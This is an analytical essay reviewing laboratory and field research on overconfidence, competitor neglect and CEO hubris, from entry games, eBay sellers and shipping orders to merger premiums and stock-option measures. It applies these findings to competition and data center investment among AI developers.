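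Most people scored well on the easy quizzes in these experiments, but coming first was no easier than on a hard quiz. If most well-funded teams can now train a capable model, the contest to lead the industry could resemble the easy quiz, because only one team can win it. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think that one would have known the answer all along, might add to the effect. Laferrière and colleagues describe an experiment by Danz (2020) in which players saw their competitors' past performances before deciding whether to compete. The bias made them rank themselves too high and value the competition more. A founder might make the same mistake when looking back at a rival's two-year struggle with a problem whose solution is now public.

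There are also reasons to expect less overplacement among insiders. Many have worked with the people they will compete against, so they know more about their rivals than a student knows about 39 strangers taking the same online quiz. They may also have seen failed projects that outsiders never heard about.

### Confidence in oneself or in one's rank

In *Market entry decisions*, Bolger, Pulford and Colman (2008) manipulated and measured the confidence of 96 people, who then played 24 rounds of an entry game, half of which depended partly on skill. They also found that confidence was largely responsible for excess entry, but their results suggest that people enter because they think they are good at the task, whether or not they think they are better than others.

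Whether absolute or relative confidence drives entry matters for a hard task like frontier AI, because people tend to overestimate their own performance on hard tasks but rank themselves too low against others. Hard markets should therefore attract too many firms if absolute confidence drives entry, and too few if relative confidence does. Cain and colleagues compared the two in two experiments, and in both, how players ranked themselves on each quiz predicted which one they entered. The number of questions they thought they had answered correctly did not reliably predict their choice in the first experiment, and did not predict it at all in the second among players who could have stayed out.

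The difference may lie in what the players had to decide. Cain and colleagues' players chose between two contests, much as a founder might choose between an AI lab and a biotechnology company. Those who chose the easy quiz and those who chose the hard one both thought, on average, that they had scored higher on the easy quiz, so their estimated scores did little to explain the choice. Bolger and colleagues' players decided whether to enter a single market, much as a founder might choose between an AI lab and a salary. Cain and colleagues' result carries somewhat more weight for AI because they told players exactly how their chances depended on their scores relative to others', and a developer's prospects also depend heavily on how it compares with its rivals.

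### Betting on uncertain odds

People may also enter a contest of skill because they like betting on themselves. Most people dislike ambiguity and prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. But many make an exception when the outcome depends on something they feel competent at. Someone who knows football, for example, may prefer betting on a match to betting on a coin toss. Grieco and Hogarth (2004), in *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence*, proposed this as an alternative explanation for Camerer and Lovallo's result.

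Students at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona took a test of 20 questions. Some took an easy version, with two possible answers to each question, and others took a hard version, with five. Each student then made six choices between two gambles. The first gamble offered a 50% chance of winning, for example, €3 and a 50% chance of losing €1. The second offered similar sums, but the chance of winning depended on how the student's score ranked among the others. A student who had beaten 70% of the others would have about a 70% chance of winning, but students didn't know their ranks. A control group faced the same choices, but the second gamble's odds were unrelated to any test, and the group wasn't told what they were.

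Students chose the uncertain gamble 47% of the time when it depended on their own score, compared with 33% in the control group. Confidence seemed to make no difference to their choice. Students who took the hard test overestimated their scores by 2.4 questions on average, and those who took the easy test underestimated theirs by 1.8, but the two groups chose the uncertain gamble about equally often.

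Grieco and Hogarth conclude that overconfidence plays no role. They showed this only for overestimation, because they measured confidence by comparing the scores students expected with the scores they got. Afterwards they asked students to place themselves relative to the others. The average answer implied a 58% chance of winning, which matched the true average because the weakest scorers had tended to leave before the gambles began. The students were therefore accurate as a group, although individuals had little idea where they stood. Odds better than 50% justified some preference for the skill-based gamble, but the preference remained when Grieco and Hogarth removed the eight highest scorers to bring the average chance down to 50%.

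A later experiment found that both explanations are partly right. *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry* (Gutierrez, Åstebro and Obloj, 2020) found that overconfidence increased entry in markets that depended on skill, but not in markets that depended on chance. It also found that people sought ambiguity in the skill-based markets regardless of how confident they were. Gutierrez told Bocconi University that this taste for ambiguity accounted for 36% of the difference in entry between the two kinds of market.

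This supports Camerer and Lovallo's explanation but makes their measure less precise. The extra entry they found when payoffs depended on skill may reflect both overplacement and a liking for betting on oneself, and only overplacement is a mistake about rivals. AI founders probably feel very competent, and nobody can tell them their odds of success. Some might compete even if they judged their rivals' ability accurately.

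### Winner-take-all markets

Laferrière and colleagues found a large amount of excess entry in an experiment that did not test skill. They put 154 students into groups of 14. In each round, a player could stay out and receive 45 points or enter a market whose total value rose with the number of entrants, up to 215 points. The entrants shared this value equally in the ordinary version, while in the winner-take-all version one entrant, picked at random, received all of it. For any number of entrants, the average payoff was the same in both versions, and in equilibrium about 3.5 players should have entered.

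On average, 4.39 players entered the ordinary market and 6.08 entered the winner-take-all market. With six entrants in the winner-take-all market, each had a one-in-six chance of winning 200 points. That chance was worth about 33 points on average, less than the certain 45 points each entrant gave up. Over 20 rounds, entry fell toward the predicted level in the ordinary market but stayed well above it in the winner-take-all market, although players learned the number of entrants after every round.

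Laferrière and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- **Undercounting.** Before each round, players guessed how many others would enter. Their guesses were about right on average. Those who entered undercounted their rivals by 1.25 players in the ordinary market and only 0.22 in the winner-take-all market, so undercounting can't explain why the second was more crowded.
- **A feeling of control over chance.** Players could bid to keep a lottery symbol they had picked, even though every symbol was equally likely to win. Those who bid more did not enter more often.
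- **The pleasure of beating others.** Laferrière and colleagues gave 53 new players the same gamble without live opponents, using the numbers of entrants from earlier groups. They took it about as often as the original players had entered, even when they knew the exact odds.

Probability weighting, in which people treat small chances as larger than they are, did fit the results. A player who treats a one-in-six chance as if it were one in four would value the gamble at 50 points and enter. Laferrière and colleagues measured how individual players weighted probabilities in separate choices, and the players who overweighted small chances accounted for most of the excess entry.

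Overvaluing small chances could matter for AI if investors and founders expect a few companies to take most of the market. A developer might count its rivals and rank itself correctly, yet still pay too much for a small chance of dominating the industry. It would look overconfident to an outsider, but correcting its view of its rivals would not fix the error. A company's finance department may be less prone to it than a student with a few minutes to decide, though investors hoping for one enormous success could still make the same mistake.

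In most entry games, players can only enter or stay out, a limitation that matters for AI. Laferrière and colleagues describe two experiments that also let players choose how much to put in. Morgan, Orzen, Sefton and Sisak (2016) found that adding an element of chance raised the number of entrants slightly and the amount entrants invested by much more. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) found that people put more effort into winner-take-all contests than into contests that divide the prize in proportion to effort. If this carries over to AI, the excess may be more in how much each developer spends than in the number of developers.

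### Whether feedback on rank removes the effect

If people misjudge how they rank because they know too little about others, learning how others performed should help. Moore and Small (2007) found that accurate information about others' performance reduced people's tendency to rank themselves too high or too low. They studied how people compared themselves with others, so their result doesn't show whether better information would also keep people out of crowded markets.

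People also need the right kind of information. In Grieco and Hogarth's experiment, students learned how many questions they had answered correctly, but not how they compared with the others, and then faced the same six choices again. Those who had taken the hard test had usually done worse than they thought, and the average number of times they bet on their rank fell from 3.2 to 1.7 out of six. Those who had taken the easy test had usually done better than they thought, and their average rose from 2.6 to 3.8. Both groups reacted as though their own scores had shown them how they ranked.

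Grieco and Hogarth call this reference group neglect, although it does not involve forgetting that rivals are self-selected. Their claim that a student should ignore her own score when judging her rank goes too far, because students with high scores usually did rank high, and students' choices matched their true chances better after the feedback. The students' mistake was to overlook that the difficulty of the test had pushed everyone's score in the same direction.

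AI developers could easily make this mistake. If cheaper computing and published methods help every lab's models improve by 30% in a year, each lab will see impressive progress on its own tests and could take it as a sign that it is pulling ahead. Labs can guard against this better than the students could, because they can run the same tests on rivals' released models, but they know much less about the models their rivals are still training.

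Competition can also keep people from getting feedback that would correct their overconfidence. *Strategic Competition and Self-Confidence* (Brilon, Grassi, Grieder and colleagues, 2024) compared a setting in which players could scare off competitors by exaggerating their own ability with one in which they had no reason to exaggerate. Overconfidence persisted only in the first setting. Players who won because nobody challenged them became as confident as if they had beaten someone. According to FernUni Schweiz, where one of the researchers works, players who had not competed tended to keep their old opinion of themselves, and hearing others exaggerate made people more confident in themselves.

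A startup that raises a large sum before it has released anything resembles the unchallenged winner. Its founders may take the investment as proof that they are better than their competitors, although so far they have only succeeded at raising money. Once the company releases models, customers and outside testers will compare them with other models, and this source of overconfidence should weaken.

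### From students to funded labs

The students in these games played for small sums. In Danková and Servátka's first experiment, they earned an average of 13.80 New Zealand dollars, or about US$11, for 50 minutes. With a billion dollars at stake, people would presumably take more care, gather information about their rivals and ask for advice. But they would also have more time to talk themselves into an attractive plan. None of these experiments used stakes high enough to show which tendency is stronger.

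The players in Camerer and Lovallo's game risked $10 the experimenters had just given them, and Grieco and Hogarth acknowledge that their own players may have felt they were gambling with the house's money. This would be a serious weakness in a study of people who put their savings into a restaurant, but it matters less for AI because the founders of a funded lab are also mostly risking other people's money. However, founders must first persuade investors, who can compare many competing proposals, which the students in these games could not do. Investors may reject founders who overrate themselves, or may find them the most convincing.

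Chwolka and Raith (2022), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, review the wider evidence on founders and consider it inconclusive. They argue that the effect of overconfidence on entry is ambiguous and may be irrelevant. The laboratory results partly support this caution, since the best-known experiment failed to replicate and the direction of the effect depends on how hard the task seems. But Gutierrez and colleagues found that overconfidence increased entry where skill mattered, so dismissing the effect would go too far.

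Even a replicated experiment could not tell us how much excess entry to expect among AI developers. The 2.7 extra entrants in Camerer and Lovallo's self-selected sessions depended on the size of the prize, the loss for failing and the number of participants. In AI, nobody announces how many developers the market can support, and a developer can enter gradually and leave if the first results are poor.

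The games are also poorly suited to detecting response neglect. In most of them, players choose at the same time, and a single test or random draw sets their ranks. Players can't improve their rank by spending more, and their rivals can't respond by doing the same. AI developers can outspend their rivals and their rivals can respond, so a developer that judged its current rank correctly might still misjudge its rank after rivals reacted.

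## Field studies of how firms judge their rivals

Field studies can test whether people still neglect their rivals when serious money is at stake. Researchers seldom know what entrants to a real market expected, so they have to ask the entrants or infer it from their actions.

### What business owners said

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 new business owners in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*. Hogarth and Karelaia report that 81% of the owners put their own chances of success at 70% or more, while only 39% gave businesses like theirs such good odds. At least 42% of the owners therefore put their own chances at 70% or more but rated similar businesses lower. The researchers had expected cautious optimism, given how many new businesses close.

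This gap suggests overplacement, though random errors and self-selection could explain part of it. It is harder to say whether the owners were also too hopeful in absolute terms. Hogarth and Karelaia cite one estimate that three-quarters of new businesses close within five years, and another that only about a third fail within four years if successful closures aren't counted as failures. By the second estimate, odds of 70% are about right, and some owners may have been too gloomy about everyone else. The owners had already committed themselves when they answered, which may have made them more hopeful. Owners who expected similar businesses to fail might have been thinking of bad bookkeeping rather than competition.

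The interviews by Moore and colleagues bear more directly on how firms judge rivals, since founders and non-founders alike explained their decisions mainly by their own competence. However, people's explanations may not match how they decided. A founder who credits her engineers may mean that they are better than her competitors' engineers, and one who doesn't mention competition may have looked for it and found little.

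Simonsohn cites older surveys, including one of Scottish knitwear manufacturers, in which managers regarded only a small fraction of their competitors as rivals. The managers may have undercounted their rivals, or they may have sensibly ignored firms too small or distant to matter.

### Sellers who choose the busiest hours

Simonsohn's own study of eBay examines sellers' actual behavior and earnings. Many bidders wait until an auction is about to close, and more than 60% of winning bids in his data arrived in the last three hours. An auction that ends at 8 p.m. therefore depends mostly on evening bidders. If sellers took competing sellers into account, the share of auctions ending at each hour would roughly match the share of bids made in that hour.

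In 14,973 auctions of popular DVDs in October 2002, bidders placed 25% of their bids between 5 and 9 p.m. Pacific time, but sellers ended 37.6% of their auctions then. The crowding cost them money. A single DVD, which sold for about $10 on average, brought in 38 cents less at around 8 p.m. than at around noon, and was about 14 percentage points less likely to sell. Sets of several DVDs, which averaged about $56, sold for $3.40 less and were about 5 percentage points less likely to sell.

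Convenience does not seem to explain why so many eBay auctions ended in the busy hours. An auction normally ended at the time of day when the seller had listed it, and many people may have listed things after work. But sellers could pay ten cents to choose another time, and those who did ended 48% of their auctions in the busy hours. Stores chose these hours about as often as everyone else, and large sellers chose them more often, at 45%. Experienced sellers chose them more often than beginners did.

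A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis went through 26 books of advice for eBay users. Fourteen based their advice on when the most buyers were online, and only two warned that other sellers would be there too. Sellers had apparently thought about when to sell but overlooked competition from each other.

This is the cleanest field evidence of competitor neglect, because the product was the same at every hour and Simonsohn could see what sellers would have earned at another time. But the decisions were small, and he expects less neglect among large firms that make the same decision repeatedly, such as restaurant chains choosing new locations. He expects more where one market is so prominent that nobody tries the alternative, and suggests this is why film studios release blockbusters on the same popular weekends. AI developers are often large, but they make few decisions of this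 size and no two are alike. They would be making the eBay sellers' mistake if too many of them built general chatbots and coding assistants because most customers want those, and too few served smaller markets.

### Ships ordered in good times

Greenwood and Hanson used dry bulk shipping, which carries cargo such as iron ore, grain and coal, to study the form of neglect that matters most for slow, expensive investments. The industry suits this purpose, according to *Sinking Ships* (Doshchyn, 2023), a later study that disputes their explanation. A ship takes one to four years to build and lasts about 25 years. Even the largest owner has only about 3% of the fleet, and one ship is much like another. An owner therefore can't scare off rivals by ordering first and has little reason to expect to offer a better product than they do. If owners still order too many ships, neither a race for dominance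 nor overplacement is a likely cause.

Freight rates jump when trade picks up because the fleet can't grow quickly and shippers have few alternatives. Owners then order new ships, which all arrive at about the same time.

Suppose a fleet has 100 ships, each ship must earn $2 million a year to cover its cost, and every ten ships added lower each ship's earnings by $1 million. A surge in trade raises earnings to $6 million per ship. Half the increase will have faded by the time new ships can be delivered, so each ship would earn $4 million if none were added. Owners keep ordering until they expect a new ship to earn just $2 million.

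| What owners expect | Ships ordered | Actual earnings per ship on delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The surge will fade, and they count all rivals' orders | 20 | $2 million |
| The surge will last, and they count all rivals' orders | 40 | $0 |
| The surge will fade, and they count half of rivals' orders | 40 | $0 |
| The surge will last, and they count half of rivals' orders | 80 | −$4 million |

In Greenwood and Hanson's model, shipowners neglect their rivals' orders and also over-extrapolate, meaning they expect high demand to last longer than it does. In data from 1976 to 2010, high earnings, high prices for used ships and heavy ordering were followed by low returns on owning a ship. Greenwood and Hanson estimate that modest errors can produce the industry's large swings. In the example, owners who knew that the surge would fade but overlooked only a fifth of their rivals' orders would order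 25 ships, and each ship would earn a quarter less than it needed to.

The two middle rows of the table show why neglect is hard to isolate. Owners who misjudge demand and owners who misjudge their rivals order the same number of ships and are equally disappointed. Separating the two errors requires a model of how quickly demand fades, and the result depends on that model's accuracy. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis that tested the same two ideas on container ships, found support for over-extrapolation but rejected competitor neglect because heavy investment had no statistically significant link with later returns. This is weak evidence against neglect, since a real link can fail to reach statistical significance.

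Moutzouris and Nomikos found that when dry bulk ships earned a lot relative to their price, their earnings tended to grow more slowly or fall afterward. Buyers evidently didn't pay as though high earnings would last. Moutzouris and Nomikos argue that a ship's price already reflects the effect of owners' investment on future earnings. Owners may still have underestimated that effect, but they can't have ignored it completely.

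Doshchyn raises a more serious objection. He extended the data to 2020 and separated global recessions from other periods. Outside recessions, he found no significant link between later returns and ship prices, earnings or investment, and his estimates were small, so he wrote that "good times do not predictably lead to bad times". During recessions, the link was strong. When ship prices were one standard deviation lower, returns over the next year were 12 percentage points higher.

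If owners ordered too many ships in booms, returns should have been predictably low after booms as well as high after slumps. Only the high returns after slumps appeared, and Doshchyn attributes them to a shortage of cash. In a recession, owners in financial trouble have to sell ships, but the likeliest buyers are other shipowners, who are also short of money and can't easily borrow. Ships then sell for less than they are worth, and buyers who can afford them earn high returns. Court-ordered auctions of ships also rose sharply in recessions, which is consistent with this explanation.

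Doshchyn attributes his disagreement with Greenwood and Hanson to his data, which cover a longer period and were constructed slightly differently, and to his use of a different statistical test. Each of these materially affected the results, which are therefore fragile. Shipping is a clear example of how response neglect would work, but researchers still disagree about whether shipowners are prone to it.

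### From ships to data centers

Companies also have to order data centers long before they can use them. If computing power is scarce and expensive today, many companies may start building at once. A company that counted only part of its rivals' construction would then overestimate what its own capacity would earn. That mistake would be costly given the sums now going into AI, but data centers differ from ships in several ways.

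AI chips lose value much faster than ships. A two-year glut uses up 8% of a ship's working life, but 40% of the life of a chip that stays useful for five years. Companies that built too much would have less time to earn their money back, but the glut would end sooner because they could shrink their capacity by not replacing old chips. The buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips.

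Demand is also likely to respond more to lower prices in computing than in shipping, because cheaper computing can find new uses while cheaper freight hardly increases the amount of cargo. If demand for computing doubled every year, it would catch up with 50% excess capacity in about seven months. But growth protects companies only if they didn't already plan for it. In the shipping example, if each extra ship lowered earnings by only half as much, owners could sensibly order twice as many ships. Owners who counted only half of their rivals' orders would still order twice the sensible number and lose just as much on each ship.

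A few companies buy a large share of all AI chips and publish their spending plans, so they should be less likely to overlook each other than thousands of shipowners are. But large buyers may have strategic reasons to build first, which makes it harder to attribute any excess building to neglect. If chipmakers can't meet all the orders, overly optimistic companies will bid up the price of chips instead of building too many data centers.

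Doshchyn thinks his results probably apply to other industries with large, expensive assets. If they apply to data centers, a shortage of cash among buyers could explain a crash in their value, so a crash would not prove that companies had built too many.

### Managers who foresaw competition

Goldfarb and Xiao (2011), in *Who thinks about the competition?*, asked whether some managers anticipate rivals better than others. They studied American local telephone markets shortly after the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened them to competition. New telephone companies had to choose which markets to enter, and large cities offered more customers but were likely to attract more rivals. More experienced and better-educated managers tended to enter markets with fewer competitors.

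Goldfarb and Xiao then estimated each manager's strategic ability with a cognitive hierarchy model, which sorts people by how many steps ahead they think. A manager at the bottom level doesn't consider what rivals will do. One at the next level expects every rival to be at the bottom, and a manager above that expects a mixture of the two. Managers who repeatedly enter markets that were bound to be crowded tend to get low estimates of strategic ability.

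Companies whose managers had low estimated ability were more likely to leave the industry early, and the estimates also predicted success in data that Goldfarb and Xiao had not used to make them. These results count against the explanation that companies entered crowded cities because better technology or cheaper capital let them win there, since such companies should have lasted longer. Weak companies with no better option could still produce this pattern, so the test doesn't settle whether poor foresight caused the failures.

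Managers' estimated ability rose after a shakeout, a period in which many companies left the industry. At least part of the rise probably came from the weakest judges leaving, though the survivors may also have learned. Neglect of rivals may therefore matter most early in an industry's life, which is roughly where frontier AI is now. The founders of AI labs are highly educated and many have years of experience, traits associated with higher ability among managers in the telephone study. But their experience is mostly in building models, which may not help them predict what other companies will do. Goldfarb and Xiao also found no evidence in their 2008 working paper that the quality of a manager's university was related to ability.

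### Start-ups and large companies

In *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022) followed about 1,000 entrepreneurs in Utah for 13 months. Their firms were small, with a median of two employees besides the founder. On average, the control group overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5%, which would compound to 80% over a year. Experience hardly helped, since the median overestimate was still 4% among firms at least seven years old. Yang and colleagues contrast this with a survey of large firms, which did not overestimate on average.

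This evidence is about overestimating growth, which can have causes other than neglecting rivals. An owner who forgot that a rival might cut prices would forecast too much growth, but so would one who overrated a new product or expected too strong an economy. The comparison between small and large firms also doesn't show that size improves judgment, because firms that forecast well may be more likely to grow.

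Large companies can also be too sure of their forecasts. When Yang and colleagues asked entrepreneurs for a range that should contain actual revenue growth 80% of the time, the ranges were 21 percentage points too narrow. They cite a study in which the ranges given by chief financial officers of major corporations were 27.7 points too narrow. A company's forecasts can be right on average and still leave too little room for surprises, including surprises from competitors.

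Google and Meta have finance departments and long records of their own results, so they should forecast their established businesses better than a new AI lab can forecast its own. That advantage shrinks when last year's revenue is a poor guide to next year's. Large sellers on eBay were more likely than others to crowd into the busy hours. If these findings carry over to AI, start-ups should be more prone to overrating themselves when they decide to enter, while the more likely mistake at Google or Meta is to underestimate how much their rivals will build. Underestimating rivals could waste far more money, but a company with large advertising profits could survive it.

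A firm's survival may be a poor sign of good judgment. Bad judges of competition tended to leave the telephone industry early, but Yang and colleagues argue that overconfident owners in Utah could stay in business by working too many hours. The median owner thought an extra hour of work was worth $3 in profit, while the corrected estimate was a loss of $70 after counting the value of the owner's time. In AI, patient investors or a profitable parent company could keep a developer going for years after it misjudged its rivals.

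Feedback may not fix the problem either. The median entrepreneur in the control group remembered making no forecasting error. When Yang and colleagues reminded other entrepreneurs each month of their past errors, they stayed just as optimistic, and the most optimistic tended to blame outside events. Entrepreneurs who put more effort into testing specific hypotheses about their businesses overestimated less. An AI developer might learn more from testing a specific belief, such as how soon a rival will match a new model, than from a general reminder that its forecasts were too high.

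### Gambles that look like mistakes

Most of these field studies infer people's beliefs from their choices, so a sensible gamble can look like neglect. In the shipping example, an owner might correctly expect 80 orders and know that each ship would probably lose $4 million a year. Ordering one could still be reasonable if there were a one-in-five chance of a boom in which each ship earned $26 million, because her average earnings would be the required $2 million. If the boom didn't come, she would lose the same amount as an owner who had overlooked half of his rivals.

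Researchers can distinguish a gambler from an owner who neglects competitors by observing many booms, because the gambler breaks even over them and the neglectful owner doesn't. Simonsohn observed thousands of auctions, so he could show that sellers did worse on average in the busy hours. The shipping studies cover several decades but far fewer booms than Simonsohn had auctions, which may be one reason they disagree. The current expansion of AI is a single boom, so even heavy losses at its end would not settle whether gambling or competitor neglect had caused them.

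## CEO hubris, merger premiums and AI acquisitions

Takeovers offer better evidence than a single boom, because researchers can study thousands of them and each has a price. When the target is publicly traded, the gap between the price paid and the company's market value is called the premium, and it is often large. In *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A Contests*, De Bodt, Cousin and Roll (2016) studied 1,935 American acquisitions between 1994 and 2014 in which buyers paid an average of 42% more than the target's share price eight weeks earlier. One explanation is hubris: chief executives trust their own valuations too much.

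### Roll's hubris hypothesis

The finance professor Richard Roll proposed this explanation in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (1986). He asks what would happen if takeovers created no value and the market price of every target were correct. Potential buyers would still make their own estimates, some too high and some too low. Those with estimates below the market price would make no offer, because shareholders won't sell for less. Only buyers who overestimated the target's value would bid, so the whole premium would be overpayment.

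Suppose a target trades at 100 and buyers' estimates of its value follow a bell curve centered on 100, with a standard deviation of 20. A lone potential buyer will bid half the time, when its estimate is above 100, and those estimates will average about 116. If there are five potential buyers and each bids its estimate, the winning bid will average about 124. These premiums of 16% and 24% appear even though the buyers as a group have no bias and there is nothing to gain from a takeover. Hogarth and Karelaia's unbiased entrepreneurs looked overconfident for the same reason.

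Sensible buyers would allow for this by asking what the target is worth if nobody else is willing to pay as much. In this example the answer is 100, so nobody would bid. Buyers who don't allow for it suffer the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction pays more than the prize is worth or gets less than it expected. Thaler (1988) points out that the curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational, but that bidding rationally is hard. Even a bidder who understands the problem may allow too little for the number of other bidders. With more competitors, a bidder must bid higher to win, but the winner is also more likely to have overestimated the prize's value.

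*The Role of Accounting Information in Investor Assessments of Corporate Takeovers* (Thornton, 1993) explains Roll's two reasons for thinking that executives make this mistake. A market price averages many people's judgments, so their errors tend to cancel out, while a takeover bid can depend on one person's judgment. Executives also make only a few large acquisitions in their careers, so they have little chance to learn.

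The hubris hypothesis predicts that the target's shareholders gain, the bidder's shareholders lose about the same amount, and the combined value of the two companies stays the same or falls slightly because of the deal's costs. Two rival explanations predict different results. One is synergy, which makes the companies worth more together than apart, and the other is an agency problem, in which executives knowingly pursue size or prestige at their shareholders' expense.

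| Motive | Target's shareholders | Bidder's shareholders | Combined value | Link between the target's gain and the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | Gain | Gain or break even | Rises | Positive |
| Agency | Gain | Lose more than the target gains | Falls | Negative |
| Hubris | Gain | Lose about what the target gains | Roughly unchanged | None |

The last column comes from *Motives for Takeovers* by Berkovitch and Narayanan (1993), who used it to separate the three motives. They concluded that synergy was the main motive in takeovers with positive total gains, although hubris also played a part, and that agency was the main motive in those with negative total gains.

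### Whether bidders really overpay

The 1981 purchase of the oil company Conoco by DuPont, a chemical company, looks like a case of hubris. Conoco's shareholders gained 71%, while DuPont's shares fell by almost 10%, and the researcher who studied the deal could find no good business reason for it. Most deals are less extreme. Thornton reviews evidence that target shareholders' average premiums rose from about 19% in the 1960s to 30–35% in the 1970s and 1980s. Over the same period, bidders' average returns around the announcement fell from 4.4% to about zero.

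However, a fall in the bidder's share price doesn't prove that it paid too much, because investors also learn about the bidder's own condition from the announcement. Suppose a company pays $7 billion for a target that will add $5 billion to its value, because it would lose $3 billion if a rival bought the target instead. If investors didn't know about the threat from the rival, the company's value will fall by $2 billion when it announces the deal. The purchase was still a good decision, since doing nothing would have cost $3 billion. De Bodt and colleagues cite one estimate that acquisitions increase buyers' value by more than 13% on average, after allowing for what such announcements reveal and for earlier rises in the buyers' share prices.

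De Bodt and colleagues therefore tested for overbidding in another way. A higher premium makes a bid more likely to succeed but leaves less profit if it does. At the premium that maximizes expected profit, the two effects of a small increase cancel out. The effects didn't cancel out in their sample, and they concluded that bidders had offered too much on average. Conflicts of interest explained part of the overbidding, and they found indirect evidence that bidders had also allowed too little for the winner's curse. The test relies on an estimate of how likely each bid was to succeed, which nobody can observe, but the result held among deals that investors regarded as almost certain to go through.

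The size of the overpayment in a particular deal is even harder to determine. Hietala, Kaplan and Robinson (2003), in *What is the Price of Hubris?*, argue that researchers can infer it from share prices in only two types of takeover contest, and that doing so is difficult in practice even then. For one such contest, they estimate that the media company Viacom overpaid by more than $2 billion for Paramount in 1994. Their findings fit either overconfidence or large private benefits to the executives in charge.

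### Pay, praise and past success

To show that hubris causes high premiums, researchers need to measure hubris separately from the premiums. Hayward and Hambrick (1997), in *Explaining the Premiums Paid for Large Acquisitions*, tried this with 106 deals. They used three signs of hubris: the buying company's recent performance, recent press praise for its chief executive, and the chief executive's apparent self-importance, judged by his pay relative to that of the next-highest-paid executive.

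Buyers that scored higher on any of the three measures, or on all three combined, paid higher premiums. The link was stronger when the board contained many of the company's own executives or the chief executive also chaired it. The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and they lost more when hubris and premiums were higher.

All three measures may reflect something other than hubris. A successful company may be able to do more with a target than other buyers could, though its shareholders should then have done better, not worse. Its shares may also be overpriced, and it may be using them to buy companies before the price falls. *Does Investor Misvaluation Drive the Takeover Market?* (Dong, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2003) found that such mispricing affects both the premiums that buyers pay and whether they pay in cash or shares. It would also be hard to distinguish AI executives by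 these measures, because almost every leading developer has recently grown fast and had admiring press coverage.

### What chief executives do with their stock options

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked instead at how chief executives handle their own money. Companies often pay them partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price, typically within ten years. An ordinary investor should rarely use such an option early, because waiting costs nothing and the share price may rise further. But a chief executive's salary, reputation and much of his wealth already depend on the company, and he can't sell the options or legally bet against the company's shares to protect himself. So once the share price is well above the fixed price, he should normally use the options, sell the shares and spread the money across other investments.

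In their main measure, Malmendier and Tate call a chief executive overconfident if he ever kept a stock option until its final year, although the shares were worth at least 40% more than the option's fixed price when that year began. With a fixed price of $50, the shares would have to be worth at least $70. For the median option held to the end, the shares were worth 253% more than the fixed price, or about $176 in this example.

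Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, found that overconfident chief executives' investment depended more on how much cash their companies generated than other executives' did. Overconfident executives overrate their projects, so they invest too much if they have the cash. They also think investors undervalue their companies, so they are reluctant to raise money by selling shares. This suggests overconfidence would lead to more excess investment at cash-rich companies such as Google and Meta than at a start-up that depends on outside funding, unless investors are as hopeful as the founder.

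In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007, published in 2008), Malmendier and Tate then applied the measure to takeovers by 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Overconfident chief executives made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years (16%), compared with 343 of 3,249 (11%) for the others, so their odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher. The gap was larger for acquisitions in other industries, which investors tend to dislike, but the difference from acquisitions within an industry was not statistically significant.

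Investors also reacted worse to bids by overconfident chief executives. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% if the chief executive was overconfident and 0.12% if not. Adjusting for the form of payment, the board's size and other factors widened the gap to more than one percentage point. Overconfident executives made up about 11% of the sample but accounted for 44% of the value that buyers' shareholders lost around bids.

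Malmendier and Tate differ from Roll on one point, arguing that an overconfident chief executive doesn't always bid more than a rational one, because he may overrate his own company even more than the target. If he would have to pay with shares he considers undervalued, he may drop out of the bidding. Overconfidence could therefore prevent some acquisitions as well as cause others.

### Other reasons to hold options

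*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) lists several reasons, other than overconfidence, why chief executives may keep their options. Holding them postpones taxes, which may appeal to executives who don't mind risk. Some executives may have insured their holdings, some may know that the shares are undervalued, and some boards don't allow executives to exercise their options.

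Malmendier and Tate replied to most of these objections. If the executives had waited because of inside information, they should have profited from it, but on average they would have done slightly better by exercising the options one to five years earlier and investing the money in a stock market index. The link with acquisitions was statistically significant only among executives who had lost by waiting. A taste for risk alone would not explain why investors reacted badly to these executives' deals. The executives were not simply inattentive either, since more than two-thirds made other transactions in their own portfolios in the two years before the options reached their final year. Taxes could explain why they exercised options late, but not why they bought more companies.

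Malmendier and Tate also counted how often leading newspapers and magazines described each chief executive as "confident" or "optimistic" and how often as "cautious", "frugal" or something similar. This measure had different weaknesses but produced similar results.

Kaplan and colleagues checked the option measure against a consulting firm's assessments of 67 people who later became chief executives of public companies, each based on an interview of about four hours. The nine who held their options too long had lower ratings for listening, openness to criticism and analytical skill, among other things. Psychologists have found similar traits in overconfident people, which supports the measure. But the nine also had lower ratings for general ability, which suggests another explanation for their bad acquisitions. Malmendier and Tate argue that such executives are not merely less able, because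 they consistently err by expecting too much. A sample of nine is too small to settle which explanation is right.

The option measure also can't show what an executive is overconfident about. Kaplan and colleagues note that research on executives counts both overestimation and overplacement as optimism. A chief executive who holds his options expects the share price to rise. He might think his company will beat its rivals, but he might instead hold a belief that isn't about them, such as that demand will grow enough for every company or that a new factory will open on time.

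The measure would be hard to apply to AI companies. Many of the most important ones have been private, so there has been no daily share price to compare with their options' exercise price. Founders also often keep shares to retain control, whatever they expect the shares to be worth.

### Overconfident chief executives and innovation

Overconfidence may help a company whose success depends on trying things that will probably fail. In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, Galasso and Simcoe (2011) used the option measure in a sample of large public companies from 1980 to 1994. Companies with overconfident chief executives produced more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The effect was larger in more competitive industries. They explain this with a model in which chief executives innovate to prove their ability, and overconfident ones underestimate the chance of failure.

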